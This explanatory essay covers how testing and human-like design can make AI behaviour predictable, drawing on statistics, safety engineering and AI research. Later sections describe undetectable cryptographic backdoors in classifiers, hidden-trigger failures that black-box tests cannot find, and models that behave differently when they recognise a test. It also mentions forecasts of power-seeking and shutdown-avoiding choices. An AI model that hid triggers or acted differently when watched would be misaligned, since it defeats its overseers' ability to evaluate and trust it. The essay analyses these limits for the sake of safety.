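# Making AI behaviour predictable to people through testing and human-like design

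## What it means for people to predict an AI system

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is predictable to the extent that people can say in advance what it will do or where it will fail. This matters because people now give AI systems work that they do not check line by line, and because the same system can behave differently when someone repeats a request, rewords it or makes it in a new setting. Developers can try to make a system more predictable in two broad ways. They can test it until they know how it behaves, or they can build it to think as people do, in the hope that people will then anticipate it as they anticipate one another.

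### Models, agents and deployment

Most of these systems contain a language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train the model rather than writing its rules by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, they first set the model's numerical weights by exposing it to an immense body of text and other data, a stage called pre-training. In post-training, they refine the model with chosen examples, and with rewards for outputs they want and penalties for outputs they do not. In deployment, the system is released to real users, and developers continue to change it while people use it.

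An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes one round of this loop. Software combines the user's goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved documents and the list of available tools into a single input. The model generates text, and the software reads that text as an action, such as a database lookup, and adds the result to the next round's input. It has little effect if a chatbot words an answer differently on two occasions, but an agent handling a refund dispute may question the customer on one run, check the account on another and pass the case to a human on a third, and everything later in the run depends on that choice.

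### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation is deliberate. At each step, a language model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Small differences compound over successive draws. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that with 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations only 20 tokens long. A setting called temperature controls how likely the model is to draw lower-scoring tokens, and at temperature zero it always takes the token with the highest score.

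Setting the temperature to zero ought to make the output repeatable, but on most commercial services it does not. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post, the AI company Thinking Machines reports asking one model to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next one, 992 texts put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, 0.1 plus 10²⁰ minus 10²⁰ comes to zero or to 0.1, depending on which operation the machine performs first. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Other people's requests can therefore change which of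 two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts came out identical. Only whoever runs the servers can make this change, and in a separate speed test the company's improved version took 42 seconds to do work that had taken 26. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still treats the problem as a current fault in ordinary testing practice.

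Researchers disagree about how much the wording of a question affects a model's answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six standard test sets, using 12 phrasings for each, and concluded that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from crude grading. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of the model Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 0.28 across phrasings under the usual automatic scoring. When another language model judged whether each answer had the right meaning, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. But human graders also checked a sample of 50 of those questions, and Gemma-2 got the same verdict under all 12 phrasings on only 86% of them. Across samples from all six test sets, the share was 73%. A model's overall score can therefore stay almost the same across phrasings while its answers to particular questions change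 between right and wrong.

Newer results differ on how much rewording a prompt changes a model's answers. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable shift in four models over 262 reworded prompts. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked 20 genes from the same data under two similar instructions. Repeating either instruction gave highly stable lists, but for some models the two instructions produced lists that barely overlapped. The instructions differed slightly in emphasis, so some of that difference may be appropriate.

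*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) uses the word "context" for everything that goes into the model in one call, including the history, the results of earlier actions and the state of the environment. A user who types the same sentence to an agent twice can therefore give the model a different context each time, for example if a web page or a customer record has changed in between.

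Finally, the provider may replace all or part of the system. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Such companies can change the weights, the standing instructions, the safety filters or the routing of requests without announcing it. The name "deepseek-chat" has been in use since May 2024, but the model behind it has gone through several versions. None of the nine companies published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering users is the one in the company's safety tests. Such changes can affect behaviour greatly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

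### Four properties that people confuse

Consistency is how far a system gives the same result when someone repeats the same task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure it by running an agent several times on each task, taking the share *p* of runs that succeed, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks. An agent that succeeds on half its runs scores 0, and one that succeeds on nine runs in ten scores 0.64. An agent that fails every time scores a perfect 1. Consistency is one part of reliability, which is how dependably a system does what people expect of it across repeated runs and changed conditions. (Current agents are far from perfectly consistent.)

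Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. If a calibrated system reports 80% confidence in each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be right. A system that succeeds nine times in ten and reports 90% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help identify which tasks it will fail. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, meaning whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures. They group both measures under "predictability", but both test an agent's estimate of its own success. Predictability to people concerns a person's forecast of the system's behaviour, and good confidence figures are neither necessary nor sufficient for that forecast to be accurate.

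Consistency also doesn't guarantee that people can predict an AI system. In *When Stability Fails*, the gene lists hardly varied when the same prompt was repeated, but a scientist who had seen one list would still have badly misjudged the effect of a small rewording.

An AI system can be predictable and still behave badly, like a chatbot that invents a reference every time a user asks for one. The Scientific American essay *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works* makes the same distinction for human beings, whom we expect to act both as we assume they will and as they should. A good system may also surprise its user. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on the reliability research, gives the example of a creative writing assistant, which would be terrible at its job if it produced the same story every time.

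### Two systems with the same success rate

Rate prediction is forecasting how often something will happen, and case prediction is forecasting what will happen in one particular case. An insurer can estimate accurately how many houses in a city will burn next year without knowing which ones. Test results are usually rates, but a person about to rely on an AI system needs to know what it will do in their particular case.

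Suppose two systems read invoices, and each has a failure rate (the share of uses in which a defined failure occurs) of 10%. The first, Patterned, fails on every handwritten invoice and no others. The second, Scattered, fails on one invoice in ten, with no visible sign of which ones. An office gives each system 1,000 invoices.

| | Patterned | Scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Errors if the office accepts everything | 100 | 100 |
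| Errors left after staff take over 100 invoices | 0 | about 90 |
| Invoices staff must take over to leave 10 errors | 90 | about 900 |
| Chance that ten typed invoices in a row are all correct | 100% | about 35% |

A test that measured only the success rate would score Patterned and Scattered equally. But with Patterned, the office can sort its post and leave nine-tenths of the work to the machine unsupervised. Staff using Scattered have to check nearly everything if they want accurate accounts, so it saves them little work.

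Patterned is easier to predict than Scattered only if somebody has noticed that it fails on handwritten invoices. The advantage then remains even if the mix of invoices changes. Suppose handwritten invoices rise from 10% of the post to 40%. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which people tested or trained a system and those in which they use it. Patterned's success rate drops to 60%, so the old rate prediction is badly wrong, but every case prediction is still right.

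Scattered also has an advantage. If its failures occur independently on each run, the office can run every invoice three times and take the majority answer, which raises the success rate to about 97%. This does not work for actions that cannot be undone, such as payments. It also does not help if "random" means that the failures are scattered among the invoices but fixed, so that the same invoices fail every time. Scattered is then perfectly consistent, but a person still cannot predict where it will fail.

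In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) compare two cars to argue that predictable failures make a system safer. The safer car always detects pedestrians by day but predictably misses many at night, so a human can take over at dusk. The other performs better overall but fails at random, so its driver never knows when to intervene. Their benchmark scores a model together with a predictor of its failures, and measures the share of cases a user could accept while keeping errors under a chosen limit. In their example, a system with 50% accuracy beats one with 66% because the first system's failures are much easier to predict.

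Rabanser and colleagues concede in their blog post that none of this would matter if failures became rare enough. For unsupervised, high-stakes work, they put the required accuracy at 99.9% to 99.999%.

### The Predictable AI framework

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) formally defines AI predictability as the extent to which someone can anticipate the key "validity indicators" of present and future AI systems in use, together with their users and tasks. A validity indicator is any measurable outcome that matters, such as correctness or safety. The definition deliberately leaves out the exact output. A company that asks a model for a marketing speech may want the speech to be surprising, but it needs to foresee whether the speech will be inoffensive and sell the product.

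The paper's central example compares six self-driving systems, each with an expected validity of 62.5%, on roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. System A's success depends only on the bends and system B's only on the fog, so people can predict either with a simple one-variable rule. Predicting systems C and D requires a rule that uses both variables. No simple rule captures when E and F succeed or fail, and there may be no pattern at all. The paper argues that, other things being equal, people should prefer the systems they can predict.

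To measure this, it takes a family *F* of possible predictors and asks how well the best of them does. For a single system with outcomes *v* (1 for success, 0 for failure) and a predictor that assigns each case a probability of success *q*, one version is:

unpredictability = the smallest average of (*q* − *v*)² that any predictor in *F* achieves

A score of 0 means perfect prediction. For Scattered, a forecaster does best by predicting 0.9 every time, which gives 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. For Patterned, the best score is 0 if *F* includes predictors that take account of handwriting, and 0.09 if it does not. Predictability therefore depends on the system as well as on who is predicting, with what information and how much effort. A system may be predictable to a large computer model trained on its past failures but not to the person using it.

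A system that always fails has an unpredictability of zero, so people who pursue predictability should also ask for validity. A fragile system can still be useful if people know its "validity envelope", the conditions under which they can expect it to work. People don't gain this knowledge just because a system behaves simply. In the paper's example, a classifier gives every item the same label, so anyone can predict its output, but they can predict its mistakes only if they already know the right labels.

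### The two remedies, and three senses of "human-like"

Testing is meant to help people predict a system better. Developers or outside evaluators run the system on many tasks, vary the wording and conditions, record where it fails, and give users a failure rate or, better, an envelope. This information is useful only if the tested behaviour carries over to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. It also reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or stated suspicion, that someone is testing it. Developers may also update a system without telling users, so the tested version may no longer be the one in service.

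Human-like design instead relies on people's existing ability to predict each other. People do this all day without running trials, and the Scientific American essay attributes this ability to experience that humans share and AI lacks. The idea is that if a machine worked as people do, its users could predict it in the same way, including in situations that no tester had thought of.

"Human-like" could mean at least three things in that proposal. A system may produce the same outputs as people, which is the direct aim of imitation learning, where a system is trained to reproduce recorded human choices. It may have the same kind of character as people. A language model, for example, can simulate a persona, a character with traits and aims, and a user who has met a patient tutor in a chat window will expect patience next time. Or it may think the way people do, which is the aim of a cognitive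 architecture, a fixed design of memories, processes and control rules.

A system can be human-like in one of these senses and not in the others. For example, a pocket calculator and a schoolchild can give the same answer to twelve times twelve but calculate it differently. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* warns that language models can mimic human-like explanations without giving the actual ones, so a reason that sounds human is evidence about a model's outputs, not about the process that produced them. For the person making the forecast, it ultimately matters only whether the system does what a human would do in the case at hand. A shared character or way of thinking is useful as a reason to expect the match to continue in untested cases.

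## What mathematics says about testing

An AI system that runs many times in testing without a failure may still have a true failure rate above zero. Elementary probability gives an upper limit on that rate, but the limit is weak when the failures that matter are rare.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that the system fails on any one use. It gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − *p*, through two with probability (1 − *p*)², and through *n* with probability

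(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To get a limit on *p*, the tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would be a rare stroke of luck, by convention a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By what statisticians call the rule of three, *n* trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were 3/*n* or higher, *n* trials would pass without a failure at most one time in 20. The probability that a particular system's failure rate is below that limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

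Rabanser and colleagues want 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for unsupervised, high-stakes work. Confirming that accuracy would take between 3,000 and 300,000 trials without a single failure.

If a system fails once in 10 million uses on average, a million trials have only about a 10% chance of revealing the failure, since the chance of missing it is (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 0.905. If the public uses the system 10 million times a day, the failure will happen about once a day. Excluding a failure rate that high takes about 30 million trials without a failure. If one of those trials fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6 failures per 10 million uses.

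### What the rule assumes

The formula multiplies the same probability *n* times, which is valid only if the trials are independent and *p* stays constant. Suppose a tester writes 1,000 questions and runs each one 1,000 times, for a million runs in total. If the system always fails on certain questions and never on others, the repetitions add no information, and the test counts as only 1,000 trials. It limits the share of questions the system fails to about 0.3%, rather than three in a million.

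The trials must also resemble later use. Suppose a developer runs 30 million trials without a failure, all in English, but one real request in a thousand is in another language. The trials put no limit on the failure rate in that language, so the overall failure rate could be as high as one in a thousand, which is 10,000 times the figure from the rule of three. For the same reason, the rule doesn't apply to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system on purpose. They may find more failures that way, but their attacks are not a random sample of what users will do.

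Test results also depend on the system staying the same. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note that repairing a fault may introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the program. High confidence in the repaired version therefore requires a new long run without failures. Developers of AI systems face this problem with every update, including unannounced ones.

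Finally, somebody has to recognise the failures. If a person needed one minute to check each output, 30 million outputs would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. An automatic grader is faster but makes mistakes. If it misses half the failures, the tester needs 60 million clean trials to establish the same limit. If it raises a false alarm on one output in 10,000, 30 million trials will produce 3,000 false alarms for someone to check.

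### Aircraft, reactors and driverless cars

Engineers faced these numbers long before language models existed. The best-known requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. But aviation certifiers left software out of the numerical requirement, because no available method gave figures they could trust for rates that low.

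In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software against a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours. At that rate, one copy of the software would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a sound estimate.

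One way to shorten the test is to repair faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% with one fault removed to 0.08% with six removed. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

One way to make software more reliable is to run three separately written programs and take the majority answer. If each fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson gave 27 versions of one program a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even teams with no contact will produce programs that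 fail together, because some inputs are hard for everybody. More testing doesn't solve this, because showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard. Running an AI system three times and taking the majority answer may have the same problem.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that a tester can run quickly. If a program makes one decision a day, and each decision takes a tenth of a second in testing, a tester could reach their target in 1.3 years. Language models have some of this advantage, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Testing thirty million short answers is feasible, but thirty million hour-long agent tasks would take 10,000 copies about four months, and someone would still have to grade them.

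Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record should lead a person to believe. They start with an observer who has no opinion about the failure rate and treats every rate as equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance of surviving another *t* hours at

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 is one half, and the chance that it will run for another million is about 0.1%. An observer who starts with more confidence will end with more, but little of that confidence will come from the test. In one example, an observer concludes after 1,000 failure-free hours that a system has an even chance of running for a million, but must already have put the chance at about 46% before the test.

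A developer's record can justify only modest prior confidence. If ten earlier systems all met the target, and the observer knows nothing else, the chance that the eleventh will meet it is 11/12, or about 92%. Even this figure assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between programs.

One response is to design systems that don't need such reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines for nuclear power, under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability had to come from a separate safety mechanism. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the later international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but still states that very high reliability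 is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

Testing driverless cars raises the same problem. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. In the RAND research institute's report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

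That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars really are 20% safer than human drivers, a test needs 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of showing it with 95% confidence. Showing a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles. Common failures are much easier to measure. The fleet could show in about a month of crash-free driving that its rate of reported crashes was no worse than that of human drivers.

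Kalra and Paddock assume that the cars don't change during testing and that the human death rate stays fixed, although that rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Driverless fleets have since driven far more than the 1.3 million miles that Google's test cars had covered by 2015, but mostly after entering service.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, a researcher objects to considering only the miles driven, because nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence before the first mile. The researcher and colleagues therefore studied how much driving without incident adds to that confidence. This approach is more realistic, but they found that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on people's initial confidence.

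### Extrapolating from the riskiest test queries

All of these calculations count each trial as a pass or a fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from a test by measuring how close each query came to producing a failure. Most of the team worked at the AI company Anthropic.

One basic measure is a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in response to that query. A query the model refuses 199 times out of 200 has an elicitation probability of 0.5%, but a tester who sent it once would probably record a pass. Testers can estimate the probability by sending the same query many times. If the behaviour is one exact output, they can calculate its probability directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each token.

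The method then has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of every query in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out the very small probabilities and rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of its rarity. The highest of 1,000 counts as a one-in-1,000 query and the tenth highest as a one-in-100 query.
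4. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it, to read off how bad the worst query in 10,000 or 100,000 is likely to be.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three shapes as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution. Far out in its tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. About 1/*n* of queries score above the worst query in a sample of *n*, so the worst score rises linearly with ln *n*. A graph of −ln *p* against *n*, with both axes logarithmic, is therefore also a straight line.

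The following numbers are invented to show the effect. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries halves −ln *p*:

| Number of queries | −ln *p* of the worst one | Chance that it fails when sent once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure. But the line predicts that a set of 100,000 queries will probably include one that fails about once in seven attempts.

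Jones and colleagues also use the same line to forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one failure when users send *n* queries once each. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), the formula behind the rule of three with a different *p* for each query. It can be high even if no single query is very likely to cause a failure.

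The researchers tested the method by generating 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, designed to extract instructions. Using two Claude models and the base models behind them, they made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the queries and compared them with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The paper's introduction gives a higher figure, 86%, for forecasts about 90,000 queries made from 900.

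The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. Many of these probabilities were tiny, so even a large ratio could be a small absolute difference. The direction of the error matters more for safety than its size. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, against 72% for the bell curve.

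These figures concern the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little computation but isn't quite what a developer wants to know. In a smaller trial on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled 100 or 500 answers per query and checked whether a key word appeared. The forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. The method also gave warning in 75% of the especially important cases, where no test query produced the key word more than half the time but one in the larger set did.

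The team also tried the method on misaligned choices, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, by varying the model's standing instructions and asking it multiple-choice questions. The average error in estimating the highest probability of a bad choice was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. They note that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

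The method fits its line to only ten points, so one unusual query can tilt it. Many of the measured tails were roughly straight, but not all. The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests, whereas real ones run to billions of queries. The team drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so the results don't show what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt to the model. Even a perfect forecast of this kind would be a rate prediction, so a developer would learn how bad the worst query is likely to be but not which query it is.

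### Failures that depend on a hidden condition

Extrapolation works only if the dangerous queries lie further along the same tail as the slightly risky ones in the test. But somebody could build a system with no such warning signs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies this case mathematically, where "black-box" means the tester sees only the system's inputs and outputs.

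The system has a hidden switch that is off for most inputs. While it is off, the system behaves exactly like a safe one. When it is on, the system causes more harm, by an amount *L* on a scale from 0 to 1. The switch is on for a share *ε* of test inputs and a larger share *δ* of inputs in real use. Srivastava gives the example of a car that its developers hardly ever test in snow, bought by someone who drives in snow on nearly every trip.

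The proof compares this system with a safe one. With probability (1 − *ε*)ᵐ, a test of *m* random inputs never meets the switch. The tester then has identical results for both systems and must give both the same estimate. But their true risks differ by at least *δL*, so the estimate must be wrong by at least half of that for one of them. Srivastava's version of the argument uses a looser constant and concludes that, for any method of estimation, the average error on the worse of the two systems is at least

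(*δL*/4)(1 − *ε*)ᵐ

Suppose a car always fails in snow and never otherwise, and snow falls on one test drive in 100,000 but on every drive after purchase. After 10,000 random test drives, there is about a 90% chance that none was in snow. The formula then gives an average error of at least 0.23, on a scale where 0 is a car that never fails and 1 is a car that always does. If the switch is on for one test input in 1,000, a tester needs 2,996 random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it on at least once. This is the rule of three again, with *ε* in place of *p*.

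A tester could try to do better by using earlier results to choose each input. But Srivastava constructs a system whose dangerous inputs are scattered so evenly that every new input has the same chance *ε* of being one, however the tester chooses it. In *m* attempts, the tester finds one with probability at most *mε*. In this construction, though, the dangerous inputs are on average just as rare in real use, so the proof shows only that the average error in the worst case is at least (*εL*/4)(1 − *mε*), which is tiny when *ε* is tiny.

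Srivastava uses cryptography to make a danger that is common in use but practically impossible to find in testing. The switch responds to a secret code that matches the rest of the input. All real users have the key needed to produce matching codes, but the tester does not. To find a match without the key, the tester would have to break a type of cryptographic function that most experts believe to be secure, though nobody has proved that any such function exists. The tester must also be unable to run the function forwards, because otherwise they could easily choose a code and work out the input that matches it.

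*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) describes a way to sabotage a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications to accept or refuse. A dishonest company hired to train the classifier can add a mechanism that changes the answer whenever part of the input contains a valid digital signature. The company can then use its secret signing key to alter almost any application very slightly and get the result it wants. The paper proves that, as long as nobody can forge the signatures, no tester without the key and with a realistic amount of computing power can find even one input on which the sabotaged classifier gives a different answer from an honestly trained one.

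In that construction, someone who read the program might notice the signature check. For certain simple kinds of network, however, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even a tester with the complete network and its training data could not tell whether the company had tampered with it, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as experts think. They proved this only for particular training methods, not for large language models.

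Both papers prove that such systems can exist, which rules out any guarantee that black-box testing will work for every possible system. Neither gives a probability that a system trained in the ordinary way is one of them, and Srivastava says explicitly that the bounds don't imply this. The constructions require the system to match a safe one perfectly when the switch is off, and the cryptographic versions also require someone to have put a lock inside it. In the models that Jones and colleagues tested, by contrast, many queries that the models normally refused had a small but measurable chance of success. Testers can hope to anticipate failures that show up at low rates like this.

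A hidden condition can also arise without sabotage. In Srivastava's example, the test set lacks snow, and a tester who thought of snow could easily add it. Evaluation awareness would be harder to deal with. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its other behaviour appears only when nobody seems to be testing it, so more tests of the same recognisable kind would hardly ever reveal that behaviour.

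## Arguments for and against building AI that thinks like people

A tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot rule out a failure that depends on some condition missing from the test. People have the same problem with each other, yet a passenger will get into a taxi without first watching the driver make thousands of journeys in snow. Supporters of human-like AI want machines that people could rely on in a similar way. Their argument has three steps:

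1. People predict one another by using their own minds as a model.
2. This works because human minds are alike.
3. An AI system whose mind worked like a human one would therefore be predictable too.

### Do people predict each other with their own minds?

In 1982, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told people about two travellers who reach the airport half an hour late for their flights. Mr Crane's flight left on time, but Mr Tees's was delayed and left only five minutes before they arrived. 96% of people said Mr Tees would be more upset. They probably imagined missing each flight and noticed which felt worse, since few of them can have known a psychological law about near misses. Philosophers call this account of prediction the simulation theory.

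But people also predict each other from learned rules. A customer can predict what a cashier will do next because cashiers usually follow the same routine, and can predict a self-service till in the same way. Where prediction relies on rules like these, an AI system can be predictable without a human-like mind, as long as it behaves consistently and users have enough time to learn how it behaves.

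Behaviour depends on roles and incentives as well as on how an agent thinks. In *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026) distinguish the internal processes that make an agent's behaviour possible from the goals, roles and institutional rules that shape it. They conclude that an AI system whose internal processes resemble a person's can stand in for people only on narrow questions. A system that reasons exactly like a bank clerk could still surprise the bank's customers because, unlike the clerk, it doesn't risk losing a job.

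Nick Chater and Simon Myers, in an article for Warwick Business School, say that people trust each other partly because they share a cognitive architecture, an evolutionary history and the experience of having a body. When a person gives a reason for an action, listeners can assume that it reflects, at least roughly, what produced the action. That assumption is much less safe with a language model. But Chater and Myers add that people often invent plausible reasons for choices whose real causes they cannot observe. In their view, people get along because they check each other's reasons by asking what the other person would do if the facts changed, pointing out contradictions, and watching for consistency over time. These checks are a form of testing, so people still need to test each other even though they share a kind of mind.

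People can also go wrong when they use their own minds to predict what others will do. In 1977, Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed guessed that 62% of other students would agree, while those who refused guessed about a third. The two estimates could not both be right, and each group seems to have assumed that other people were like them.

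Stanley Milgram found a much larger error in people's predictions during his work on obedience, published in 1963. In his experiment, volunteers were told to give another person what seemed to be increasingly severe electric shocks. Milgram asked 14 psychology students how many people out of 100 would continue to the highest level, and the highest guess was three. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 volunteers did. The students shared a species, a culture and a town with the volunteers, but they had never been in that situation. This is a serious problem for the shared-mind argument, because its main attraction is that people could predict a human-like system in situations that nobody had tested.

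It is also unclear how similar to a human mind an AI has to be for people to predict its behaviour. Minai (2025) notes in *Bounded Alignment* that people understand why a bird flies away from them and why a bee stings when they swat at it, since they too run from danger and fight back. These predictions need only a few shared drives, but they are crude. Decades of research have given scientists only limited insight into the minds of rats and chimpanzees. Even a small difference can lead to wrong predictions. Someone who cannot feel pain resembles other people in almost every respect, but others would mispredict how they react to touching a hot stove. An AI system needs to resemble people in whatever produces the behaviour being predicted, and its designers may not know what that is.

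### Cognitive Emulation

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) turned the shared-mind argument into a research plan. Conjecture was a London company founded in 2022 to work on AI safety. It hoped for AI that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess", and it set out five principles:

1. Emulate the logic of human thought, not the brain. A step of reasoning can run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as it gives the result that a human mind would logically reach and nothing unexplained happens in the background.
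2. Minimise "Magic", Conjecture's word for computation that works without anyone understanding how. Developers cannot avoid it completely, but they should keep track of where they use it and why.
3. Predict, track and bound the system's capabilities, so that it cannot pass unnoticed from a harmless range of ability into a dangerous one. With the language model GPT-3, people were still discovering new capabilities long after its release.
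4. Stay within the human range. Laws and institutions assume that everyone has roughly human limits. As a test, it should be possible to replace the people in any arrangement with these systems without drastically changing how it behaves.
5. Make the systems about as "corrigible", or open to correction and redirection, as people are. Employers can pay workers to do many kinds of task. Conjecture expected this flexibility to come naturally with human-like thinking, and thought that developers could mostly leave out emotions, values and desires.

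When uncertain, such a system was supposed to fail as a human would, rather than in a completely unpredictable way. Conjecture argued that people know from long experience where human thinking works tolerably well, and how much damage it does when it goes wrong. It did not claim that humans are inherently safe, and it accepted that a malicious or careless user could still cause a disaster.

A few months later, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) described how the systems would work in practice. Developers would break a task into the steps a person would take, and use the most specialised model or software that could handle each one. Users could read the steps, edit them and intervene. The systems would include no autonomous agents, and no single large model would control the whole process.

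A second argument for predictability has little to do with whether AI thinks like people. If a system writes out its steps, users can read them to predict what it will do, much as passengers use a railway timetable to predict when trains will run. This might work even if human-like thinking doesn't make AI predictable, but only if the written steps actually determine what the system does.

### The objections, and what Conjecture built

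In the discussion below *Cognitive Emulation*, an amateur chess player objected to the chess slogan. They wrote that they look only a few moves ahead, and that most of their skill comes from an intuition they built up through many games and puzzles but cannot explain or pass on. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, seemed to them to play in the same way. Conjecture's definition counts much of human intuition as Magic, so a faithful copy of a chess player would contain a lot of it. A system that could explain every move would not be playing chess as people do.

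Another reader objected that humans are a poor standard because they are hard to interpret, hard to persuade and easy to manipulate. A commenter with a background in neuroscience replied that an artificial copy would be much easier to manage than a person, because its developers could read every connection, wipe its memory, restore an earlier state, and run it through test scenarios thousands of times. This is a good answer, but all of these advantages come from inspection and testing, not from the system being human-like.

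Igor Ivanov, in *A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation*, asks whether a system is still at a human level if it writes in seconds what takes a person hours, or answers every email at once. Many institutions depend on human slowness in ways that nobody planned. For example, protesters need time to organise, which helps authoritarian governments suppress them. Other critics worried about copies. One pointed out that anyone who wants a single human-level worker at human speed can hire a person. If a company ran a thousand copies at a thousand times human speed, they would do a million years of work every year. People have no experience of predicting an organisation like that, even if each member is human-like.

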